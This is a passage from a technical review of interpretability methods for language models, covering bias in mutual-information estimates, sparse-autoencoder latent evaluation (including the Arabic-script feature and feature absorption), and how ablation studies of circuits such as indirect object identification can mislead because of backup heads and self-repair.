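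Binning can discard information. Suppose a factor has four equally common values, and a latent responds to them with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The latent determines the factor exactly, so it provides 2 bits. But if we divide the range into 20 equal bins, each about 50 wide, 1 and 10 land in the same bin and the estimate falls to 1.5 bits. Stretching or squeezing a latent's scale can change the binned estimate, even though the true mutual information stays the same. This may help explain why Joshi and colleagues found that information-based scores performed poorly when each latent was a curved function of one factor. Equal-width bins seem a particularly poor choice for SAE latents, whose activations are mostly zero with a few large values.

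Finer bins lose less information but make a second error worse. In a finite sample, two unrelated variables almost never look perfectly unrelated, and mutual information cannot be negative, so chance patterns always push the estimate up. If the variables have r and c possible values and there are N examples, the estimate for unrelated variables averages about

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

If a latent and a concept are independent, their estimated mutual information still averages about 0.026 bits with 20 bins for each variable and 10,000 examples. This is negligible compared with the 4.3 bits of entropy in a variable spread evenly over 20 bins. With 1,000 examples, the average is roughly ten times as large. If the latent and concept are each recorded only as present or absent, the average with 1,000 examples is about 0.0007 bits.

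### Picking the best of many latents

That tiny average can give false comfort, because researchers rarely report an average latent. They score every latent in an SAE against a concept and report the best one. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, none of them related to the concept or to each other, and we treat each as simply on or off. We have 1,000 labelled examples, and the latents and the concept occur often enough for the usual chi-squared approximation to hold. If we multiply a latent's estimated information by 2N ln 2, or about 1,386, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The average of that distribution is 1, which gives the 0.0007 bits above. The largest of 16,384 draws is typically about 17, so the best latent scores

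17 / 1,386 ≈ 0.012 bits

This is about 17 times the average and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13 with the concept. If we had chosen the latent in advance, it would have scored this well only about once in 22,000 attempts, so an ordinary significance test would make it look like a discovery.

The number of examples matters much more than the number of latents. Doubling the SAE's width would add only about 0.001 bits to the best score, while cutting the examples to a tenth would raise it roughly tenfold. A latent that provides 0.19 bits about a concept, like the ones above, is so far above 0.012 bits that it is very unlikely to be a fluke. Selection is a more serious problem for weak associations and small labelled sets, and for rare concepts, whose total entropy may be less than 0.1 bits.

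Most of this inflation cancels in the gap, because the second-best of the unrelated latents is also inflated by chance and trails the best by only about 0.0014 bits on average. The simplest way to correct the mutual information itself is to choose the latent on one set of examples and score it on another, where an unrelated latent would average about 0.0007 bits. Alternatively, one can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search many times to see how high the best score gets by chance. Unlike the calculation above, shuffling accounts for correlations between latents.

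### Scores for encoders that learned nothing

Joshi and colleagues examined the same problem for the scores used to check whether a network has recovered the true factors. They generated artificial factors and calculated the latents from them by formula, without training any networks. They therefore knew exactly how good each "encoder" was, and any wrong score had to come from the measure. Most experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples, with results averaged over five seeds.

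Their main target was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with a different latent to maximize the average absolute correlation. Of 62 papers they reviewed on recovering hidden factors, 25 used MCC and none used the mutual information gap. One of their encoders output random numbers unrelated to the factors, so it should have scored near 0 on every measure. With as many latents as factors, and half as many latents as samples, its MCC was 0.83.

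The cause is again selection. The correlation between two unrelated variables in n samples is typically about 1/√n in size, and the largest of m such correlations is around √(2 ln m / n). Joshi and colleagues summarise this as a rule that MCC is unreliable whenever the number of latents exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. But their formula doesn't depend on the ratio m/n alone. The value they list for a ratio of 0.5 is 0.48, which fits 10 latents and 20 samples. For 4,096 latents and 8,192 samples, which have the same ratio, the formula gives less than 0.05. For the 16,384 latents and 1,000 examples above, the ratio is over 16, and the formula gives 0.14, close to the 0.13 calculated from the chi-squared distribution. So the rule seems too strict for wide SAEs with thousands of labelled examples, though it is a fair warning for small samples, since the floor would be about 0.24 with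 4,096 latents and 300 samples. They also recommend calculating every score for a random encoder of the same size and reporting it next to the real one, which is safer than relying on the rule.

R² is the share of a factor's variation that a model can predict from all the latents together. It was the only one of the main measures that stayed near zero for random encoders under all conditions, because Joshi and colleagues fitted the model on some samples and scored it on others. But R² cannot distinguish latents that match the factors one to one from latents that mix them all.

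Joshi and colleagues did not study the mutual information gap as closely as some other measures, but it did poorly in their supplementary tests. Random encoders scored noticeably above zero. The gap could not be calculated with 50 samples, and they suggest using at least 500 for scores of this kind. Perfect encoders scored below 1, even when the factors were independent.

When the factors were correlated, MCC was too high for encoders that mixed them, and the gap was too low for a perfect encoder. MCC rose towards 1 as the correlation grew, because any mixture of nearly identical factors resembles each of them. The gap fell from about 0.8 with independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99. At that correlation, and with bell-shaped factors, a latent that perfectly tracks one factor also provides about 2.8 bits of information about another, so the second-best latent for a factor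 is nearly as informative as the best. This problem can also affect language models, because concepts in text are rarely independent. An SAE with one clean latent for "French" and another for "Paris" could have a low gap for both simply because the two often appear together.

These encoders were artificial, and the study did not cover discrete factors, which researchers usually use to label concepts in text. It shows that the measures can fail under conditions common in SAE research, but not how often they fail on trained SAEs.

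### Estimates whose sign depends on the seed

A table of counts is enough to estimate the mutual information between one latent and a yes-or-no concept. A whole layer, or many latents together, can take too many combinations of values to count, so researchers often use neural estimators. These train a second network, called a critic, to distinguish genuine pairs (a representation and the property that belongs to it) from shuffled ones. The better the critic does this, the more information about the property the representation must contain.

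Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) audited this approach in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* after one of their own findings failed to replicate. They had studied whether ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, loses more information about interactions among three or four positions than about simpler effects as its layers process a sequence. They used measurements of 149,361 variants of a small protein domain with mutations at four positions, where the effect of one mutation can depend on the others. The first run suggested that ESM-2 loses more information about the interactions, with a contrast of −0.107. A second run with identical code, data and seeds gave −0.017, and other reasonable ways of shuffling the pairs gave values from −0.011 to +0.015.

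Part of the problem was the quantity they had chosen. It compared the information in the last layer with the information in whichever layer had the most. Each layer's estimate is noisy, so the highest one tends to be too high, for the same reason that the best of many latents is. For the audit, they replaced it with a direct comparison at layer 30, subtracting the average score for interactions among three or four positions from the average for simpler effects. They calculated this with four estimators and three seeds each:

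| Estimator | Difference at layer 30 across three seeds |
|---|---|
| MINE (the original) | +0.143 to +0.284 |
| SMILE | +0.172 to +0.235 |
| Bounded-DV | +0.134 to +0.204 |
| InfoNCE | −0.116, +0.041, +0.091 |

Three estimators consistently gave higher mutual information estimates for the simpler effects. With InfoNCE, the sign of the difference changed between seeds, so a single run could have supported either conclusion. InfoNCE had passed the usual checks. It recovered a strong artificial signal with little variation between seeds and gave estimates near zero where there was no signal. The instability appeared only on the weaker signal in the real data.

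Using the same seed does not guarantee the same score. For one combination of layer, positions and seed, the original run scored −0.064 and the replication +0.623. When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues ran the same code again on two machines with different graphics processors, one machine reproduced the original score exactly and the other reproduced the replication's score. This was a single case, and the machines also differed in other ways, so it only suggests that the hardware may matter.

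They also tried ridge regression, a linear method that always gives the same result on the same data. Averaged over layers 1 to 30, it explained 98% of the variance in the effects of single positions, 96% for pairs, 91% for triples and 82% for all four together. This agrees with the three stable estimators. Ridge regression measures only what a linear model can read from the representation, and the more complex effects may themselves be noisier, but it is a useful cross-check that takes very little compute.

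Stable estimates can still be wrong. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tested MINE, SMILE and Bounded-DV on artificial data with a known amount of information, using representations of 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions and about 7,400 training examples. All three gave consistent results across seeds and ranked stronger signals above weaker ones, but they recovered much less information than the data contained. For the stronger of two signals, a critic given only the one direction that contained the signal recovered 98.7% of the true value with 4,096 dimensions and 93.3% with 5,120. Giving the critic that direction both located the signal and reduced the input to one dimension, so the test doesn't show which of the two improved the estimate.

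## The Arabic-script feature: several kinds of evidence for one feature

Nobody has a complete list of the factors behind ordinary text, but a short program can label a few easily recognised concepts. Bricken and colleagues used such concepts to test a handful of latents from their one-layer language model. Their most detailed case is a latent that fires on Arabic script, one of 4,096 in a single SAE. They checked whether it fires only on Arabic script (specificity), whether it fires on all Arabic script (sensitivity), and whether its effect on the model's output makes sense. They also compared it with single neurons and looked for a counterpart in a second model. The latent did well on most of these tests, but it missed some Arabic text, and later work suggests that such gaps are hard to avoid in SAEs.

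### Specificity

To label the text, Bricken and colleagues calculated a log-likelihood ratio for each token:

score = log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

Here s is a string that ends at the token, P(s) is its probability in the data as a whole, and P(s | Arabic script) is its probability in Arabic-script text. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script). This is easy to estimate because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps Arabic characters in separate blocks. Bricken and colleagues set P(Arabic script | s) to 1 if every character in the string comes from those blocks, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, so the score is about 6.6 in the first case and −16.4 in the second. Most text gets one of these two values. For tokens that contain only part of a character, they instead sampled real occurrences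 and counted how often the token belonged to Arabic script.

By this measure, Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, about 600 times its share of the data. The figure rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Weak activations have less effect on the model's output, and most of the latent's total activation comes from Arabic text, so the description "fires on Arabic script" is accurate for the activations that affect the output most. Still, counting every non-zero activation as a detection of Arabic script would be wrong about one time in five. Some of these errors may come from the labelling, which treats punctuation inside an Arabic sentence as non-Arabic.

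This latent would look unimpressive if judged by mutual information, because Arabic script is so rare that even a perfect detector could provide only about 0.014 bits.

### Sensitivity, and the limits of the labels

Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activity and the Arabic-script label was 0.74. If the latent were simply on or off, this correlation and the 81% specificity would imply that it fires on about two thirds of Arabic tokens (0.74² / 0.81 ≈ 0.68). This is only a rough estimate, because the correlation also depends on how strongly the latent fires.

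Other latents fire in the gaps. In a random sample of text, the main latent failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another latent specific to Arabic script fired each time. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the main latent fires only on the second, and a different latent fires on the first. The SAE therefore represents Arabic script with several latents, none of which covers all of it.

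Bricken and colleagues tested three other latents in much the same way:

| Latent | Correlation with the computed label | Correlation with its counterpart in a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 (data encoded as letters and digits) | 0.38 | 0.85 |

A low correlation with the label can come from a poor latent or a poor label. The base64 label, for example, also covers hexadecimal strings, for which the SAE has a separate latent. The DNA label excludes sequences that contain a space, such as "TGG AGT". In a sample of cases where the DNA latent and the label disagreed, the latent was right in all but two.

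### Effects on the output

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the logits is approximately linear, so researchers can estimate it by multiplying the latent's decoder direction by the weights that follow. For the Arabic-script latent, most tokens had values clustered around zero. A small separate group of tokens had much higher values, and these were Arabic characters or parts of them.

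These weights could exaggerate the latent's importance. The effects might be too small to matter, or the latent might fire only where the rest of the network has already made Arabic tokens very unlikely. So Bricken and colleagues also ablated the latent throughout a passage, leaving the rest of the layer's activations unchanged, including the part the SAE had failed to reconstruct. In one short passage, the ablation made the model worse at predicting every Arabic-script token and better at predicting a full stop. In all the passages they examined, the only tokens the latent made less likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use, and its effects were larger where it was more active.

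They then did the opposite by holding the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10". The output changed as one would expect from a latent that promotes Arabic script.

### Neurons and a second model

Bricken and colleagues found no neuron that the SAE could have copied to produce the Arabic-script latent. When they looked at the 20 examples that most activated each neuron, Arabic script appeared only once. The latent's decoder direction draws on many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small fraction of its activity. Anyone who studied this model one neuron at a time, as in the image-classifier experiments, would almost certainly have missed the feature.

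They also trained a second model with the same design and data but a different seed, trained an SAE on it, and searched for the latent whose activity best matched the original. The best match had a correlation of 0.91. It also responds to Arabic script and is somewhat more specific than the original at low activations. Picking the best of 4,096 candidates cannot explain a match this close. If the latents were unrelated and the 41 million tokens independent, the best correlation would typically be only about 0.0006. The median correlation with the best match was 0.72 across all the latents in the first SAE, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This test is more demanding than retraining an SAE on the same activations because the language model changes too.

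Two latents can look similar when one compares their activations but different when one compares their logit weights. The logit weights of the two Arabic-script latents had a correlation of only 0.23, because most tokens have small weights that vary almost at random between the models. A more extreme pair fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predicts the full stop that follows. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Bricken and colleagues got better agreement when they multiplied each latent's activation by its weight for the token that actually came next, which ignores tokens that were unlikely to occur.

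### Why combine the tests?

An SAE learns from activations alone, so specificity and sensitivity cannot show whether a latent reflects the model or only the text. But this means that nothing in the SAE's training would make a latent that fires on Arabic script also raise the probability of Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues argue that when a latent's activations and effects fit the same interpretation, we can be confident that it is connected to the model's function. A polysemantic unit could pass the ablation test, but the specificity test helps to rule one out. The latent also has a counterpart in the second model, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

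This reasoning seems sound, but the tests are less independent than they look. Specificity and sensitivity rely on the same label, and both models learned from the same data. The output test is also fairly easy to pass for this concept, because Arabic text is usually followed by more Arabic text. A model that used Arabic context at all would probably use it to predict Arabic tokens. A less obvious effect, predicted in advance from a latent's interpretation, would be more convincing.

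Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that results from one layer may not carry over to a deeper model. Later layers can transform a latent's contribution in complicated ways, which makes its effect on the output harder to calculate. They also describe the four latents as cherry-picked, because each concept had to be one that a simple program could recognise. Another of their latents seems to track text about fantasy games, for which no comparable program exists. The Arabic-script latent shows that an SAE can find a unit that passes all these tests, but it doesn't show how many latents would pass them.

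### Measuring sensitivity without labels

One way to test more latents is to generate new text for each one. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 short passages on which a latent fires, gave them to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. They left out any description of the latent because if they had included one, a low score could have meant that the description was wrong. When they tried adding automatically generated descriptions, the new passages activated the latents less often.

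They applied the method to an SAE with about a million latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. Most latents fired reliably on the new passages. But of 1,347 latents with an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on five or fewer of their ten passages, and 23 fired on two or fewer. Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, though 82 is only 6% of the group. Some of the low results could also be due to chance, because each latent was tested on only ten passages. A latent that fires on 70% of similar passages in the long run would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time, though it would almost never fire on two or fewer.

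Because the new passages might not resemble the old ones, human annotators compared 102 passages with examples that activate a latent, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 failed passages as unrelated.

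This doesn't quite prove that the latents are unreliable. A latent could perfectly track something narrower than readers notice, and so not activate on some passages that look the same to them. But if the examples all look like harmful requests, someone might use the latent to monitor for harmful requests, and it would miss some of them.

Sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Wider SAEs also had lower sensitivity in all seven smaller SAE designs that Tian and colleagues tested. To get enough usable examples, the researchers excluded latents that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. This removed 51% of the latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, so the averages provide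 little evidence about the rare latents that are a main reason for building wide SAEs.

### When paraphrases push a latent out

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked at rarer latents in TopK SAEs, which score every latent on each input and keep only the k highest. They paraphrased texts and measured how often a latent that was active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. They counted a latent as rare if it was active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs. To separate the effect of k from the effect of width, they trained SAEs on the language model GPT-2 with every combination of three values of each, using three seeds per combination:

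| | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of rare latents, by k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Sensitivity of rare latents, by width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising k clearly lowered the sensitivity of rare latents, while width made little difference. But reconstruction improved as k rose, so choosing k by reconstruction error would have selected the least sensitive SAEs.

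The reason seems to be that the scores just above and just below the cutoff get closer together as k grows. At k = 128, the scores of the last latent included and the first one excluded differed by less than 0.01 on 54% of inputs, compared with 10% at k = 32. A small change in wording can then reorder the latents. In one case, a rare latent fell from 128th, the last rank inside the cutoff, to 155th after the sentence was paraphrased.

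Huang and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewards keeping an active latent ranked above its closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely affected reconstruction. Sensitivity rose much less in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.929 to 0.946, and fell slightly in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.647 to 0.639.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with width but rose with the number of active latents. But Tian and colleagues tested latents on individual tokens, whereas Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text and ran the SAE on the average. An SAE that learned to reconstruct individual tokens may behave oddly on averages, and averaging could easily hide the response of a latent that fires on one word. Some latents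 also track wording, so they should change when a text is paraphrased. The paraphrase results are therefore better evidence of how a cutoff can make latents unreliable than of how unreliable latents are in ordinary use.

### Feature absorption

The cause of one common kind of failure is better understood. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that seem to detect a word's first letter, because the correct answer is always known. In a Gemma Scope SAE, they found a latent that tracks "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81 but does not fire on "short", even though the language model can still spell the word. Another latent in the SAE fires on variants of "short" and has absorbed the information about the first letter.

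Absorption differs from splitting, in which a concept divides along a recognisable line. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Someone who finds both can combine them into a "starts with L" detector. With absorption, the main latent has exceptions that nobody would guess from its examples. The Arabic-script latent does not fire on "al-", which could be due to absorption or splitting. To find out, one would have to check whether the latent that fires instead also carries a general "Arabic script" direction.

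Absorption lowers an SAE's loss, as the first section explained, and the reduction can be considerable. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each would have a penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent whose direction is halfway between the two can reconstruct the same activation vector perfectly with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. This reduces the penalty by almost 30%, provided that the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short".

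Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy example with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that the second feature occurred only with the first, the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's decoder direction became a combination of both features. An SAE can therefore fail to recover the true features even when all of them are sparse directions, as the method assumes.

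### Detecting absorption

Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best identifies words starting with S. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other words, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Of all the latents active on "short", it was by far the most important for predicting the correct first letter. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect, so the latent helped predict the first letter through that direction and not through something else it encodes about the word.

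Their general detector automates this. It finds the main latents for a letter, then collects the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of those latents. For each word, it estimates how much ablating each latent would change the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters. It counts a case of absorption if the largest effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0 and the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

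Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones, so it could account for part of the decline in sensitivity with width. The rates they report are probably too low, because their detector misses cases in which several latents absorb the feature together, or in which the main latent fires weakly instead of not at all. The detector also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it makes its prediction, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

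Karvonen and colleagues changed the detector to deal with these problems. Their version doesn't ablate anything. It measures how far the activation vector extends along the probe's direction, and how much each latent contributes to that. A latent's contribution is

z_i × (d_i · p)

where z_i is its activation, d_i its decoder direction and p the probe's direction. According to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a word counts as fully absorbed when the main latents are silent and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the total. A second score covers partial absorption, in which the main latents supply less than the total and up to three others make up some of the difference.

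This version works at any layer, but it cannot show that the model uses the probe's direction. A latent might contribute to that direction only because its own happens to overlap with it. Ablation tests whether the model uses the direction, but only where the model still reads the information from that position. Both versions need a probe for a known concept, so neither can find absorption in a concept nobody has labelled.

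Absorption can also make ablation experiments misleading. Setting the "starts with S" latent to zero would change nothing on the word "short", because the latent is already zero there. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the word's first letter. Ablating the "short" latent would remove the first-letter information, but probably also much of what else the model represents about the word.

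## Indirect object identification: what removing a part shows

Ablating a latent can also change nothing because another part of the model compensates. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) first found this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They traced the model's answer to a small set of attention heads, the units of a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. But when they removed the heads that write "Mary" to the output, the model did the task almost as well as before.

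### How the model finds "Mary"

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that together perform a task. The circuit for this task contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, and its core works in three steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the name movers from attending to "John". The name movers, three heads in late layers, then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps because this limits the loss when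 the model is wrong.

To check whether they had missed any name movers, the researchers removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now wrote the answer, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, while the other four had behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally.

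Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit of 26 heads. When they removed every head outside it, the logit difference was 87% of the full model's, a gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, so a circuit can match the full model and still leave out heads that the model can fall back on. They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still performed alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, so the 26-head circuit was also incomplete.

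### Why the effects of removals don't add up

Two small examples show what can go wrong when one removes parts one at a time. Suppose a network's output depends on two parts, a and b, which both equal 3, and removing a part sets it to 0. In one network the output is the larger of the two, max(a, b), and in the other it is the smaller, min(a, b):

| | max(a, b) | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both parts | 3 | 3 |
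| Cost of removing a | 0 | 3 |
| Cost of removing b | 0 | 3 |
| Sum of the two single costs | 0 | 6 |
| Cost of removing both | 3 | 3 |

A part is necessary if removing it makes the output worse, and sufficient if it can produce the output without the others. In the first network, either part is sufficient alone, so ablating one at a time makes both seem unimportant. In the second, both parts are necessary, so removing either one eliminates the whole output, and the single effects add up to twice the total. If the parts of the first network are unequal, say a = 5 and b = 3, removing a lowers the output by 2 and removing b has no effect, although removing both lowers it by 5.

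The name movers and their backups resemble the first network. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of those heads' individual effects.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. In four models, the separate effects of removing the five main induction heads and removing the rest of their group added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group. This could mean that the two sets of heads depend on each other, or simply that removing one set destroys most of the behaviour, so removing the other as well has little further effect.

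Gong and colleagues prove that if a backup is completely inactive in the intact model, its activation, gradient and ablation effect there can all be identical to those of an irrelevant part. Distinguishing the two then requires removing the main part first. Their method measures the effect of ablating each remaining head before and after removing the name movers, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was detecting backups for the name movers in particular. The ranking was still far from perfect, with an average precision of 0.56, where 1 would mean that all eight backups came first.

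*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) addresses the same concern in its definition of importance. Parts are unimportant only if removing any combination of them, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged. By that standard, a and b cannot both be unimportant in the max network.

### What to put in a part's place

Researchers mostly replace a part's activation with one of four values: zero, its average, its value on another input (resample ablation), or the constant that reduces the model's performance least. Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

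The choice can change the result completely. Suppose a part's activation is 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half. One network goes on to compute a − 10, which is −1 or +1. Another uses only the size of a − 10, which is always 1, so it doesn't matter to this network whether the part says 9 or 11. The average squared change in the result is:

| Replacement | Network that uses a − 10 | Network that uses only its size |
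|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 81 |
| Average (10) | 1 | 1 |
| Value from a random input | 2 | 0 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0 |

Replacing the part's activation with zero makes the part seem vital to both networks, because both rely on that activation being somewhere near 10. Replacing it with its average, 10, removes only the variation around 10. But the activation is never exactly 10 on real inputs, and in the second network this unfamiliar value causes all the damage. A replacement value taken from a random input is always a natural one. In the first network, though, it does twice as much damage as the average, because half the time it inserts the wrong answer instead of no answer.

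Each replacement tests something different. Replacing the part's output with zero shows what happens when that output disappears, including any constant that later layers rely on. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses zero for this purpose and treats a large effect as evidence only that the model needs the heads when their output is removed completely. Replacing the output with its average shows whether its variation from input to input matters. Resampling shows what happens when the part responds to the wrong input. The best constant shows how well the rest of the model could do if the part provided no information about the input.

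The average also depends on which inputs are included. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the information about which name was repeated but keep the grammar, so they averaged over sentences from the same template with three different random names. Averaging over the original sentences, which all repeat a name, would have preserved the fact that some name was repeated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes later work in which an artefact of mean ablation made the circuit look better than the full model on some variants of the task.

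Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, or information that contradicts the rest of the model's activations. If we replace a name mover's activation with one from a sentence about Alice, the model may predict "Alice", and this error is weak evidence of how much the model needed the original information. No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average than the best constant, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that constant's to spoofing.

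The best constant does the least damage by definition, but the size of the difference is informative. For the median component of GPT-2 small on this task, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the average and 18% as much as a value from another input. If Li and Janson are right, most of what the older methods measured was spoofing. They also compared each method with a more careful one that takes the activation from the same sentence with different names. The best constant ranked the components most similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with about 0.83 for both averages and random inputs and 0.59 for zero. However, using the best constant requires a new search for every component and task.

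Setting a neuron to zero can even strengthen the signal that doing so is supposed to remove. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help models judge whether a statement is true. They put every replacement value on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives −2 on this scale, which makes the statement look more false than the false one. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives +2, which doubles the original signal.

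Natural values don't remove the problem entirely, because an ordinary activation can still be inconsistent with the activations around it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that ablation can create combinations of activations that no input would produce. The model wasn't trained on these combinations, so its response to them may reveal little about how it normally works.

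### How much models compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete played. They first calculated each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output alone adds to the logit of the most likely next token. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the direct effect, even though the ablation could also have disrupted later layers and made the fall larger.

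At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backups in GPT-2 small, since it trains a network to work with parts missing. But McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

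Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from models running on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete, and it varied a great deal, even for the same head. The model might make up for little of the loss on one token and overcompensate on another, doing better without the head. They thought a single mechanism was unlikely to be responsible.

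One contributor is surprisingly mundane. Before a model calculates its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by less and all the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks enough to raise everything else by 2%. The change in the logit is then

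0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

so a 2% change in scale has made up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat the number as a rough indication. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to it, though they studied neurons in other models and on one narrow task.

### Backups and counterweights

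Some of the remaining compensation comes from parts that were already counteracting the ablated part. McGrath and colleagues found that late layers often lower the logit of the token that earlier layers promote, and lower it less when one of those earlier layers is ablated. Rushing and Nanda give a simple example in which one part adds 1 to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first part also removes the second part's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

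This looks the same as a backup in the ablation results, but here the ablation is accurate. In the example, the first part's net contribution was 0.3, as the ablation measured, and the direct effect of 1 overstated it. With a backup, the intact model may rely entirely on the main part, and the ablation understates that part's importance.

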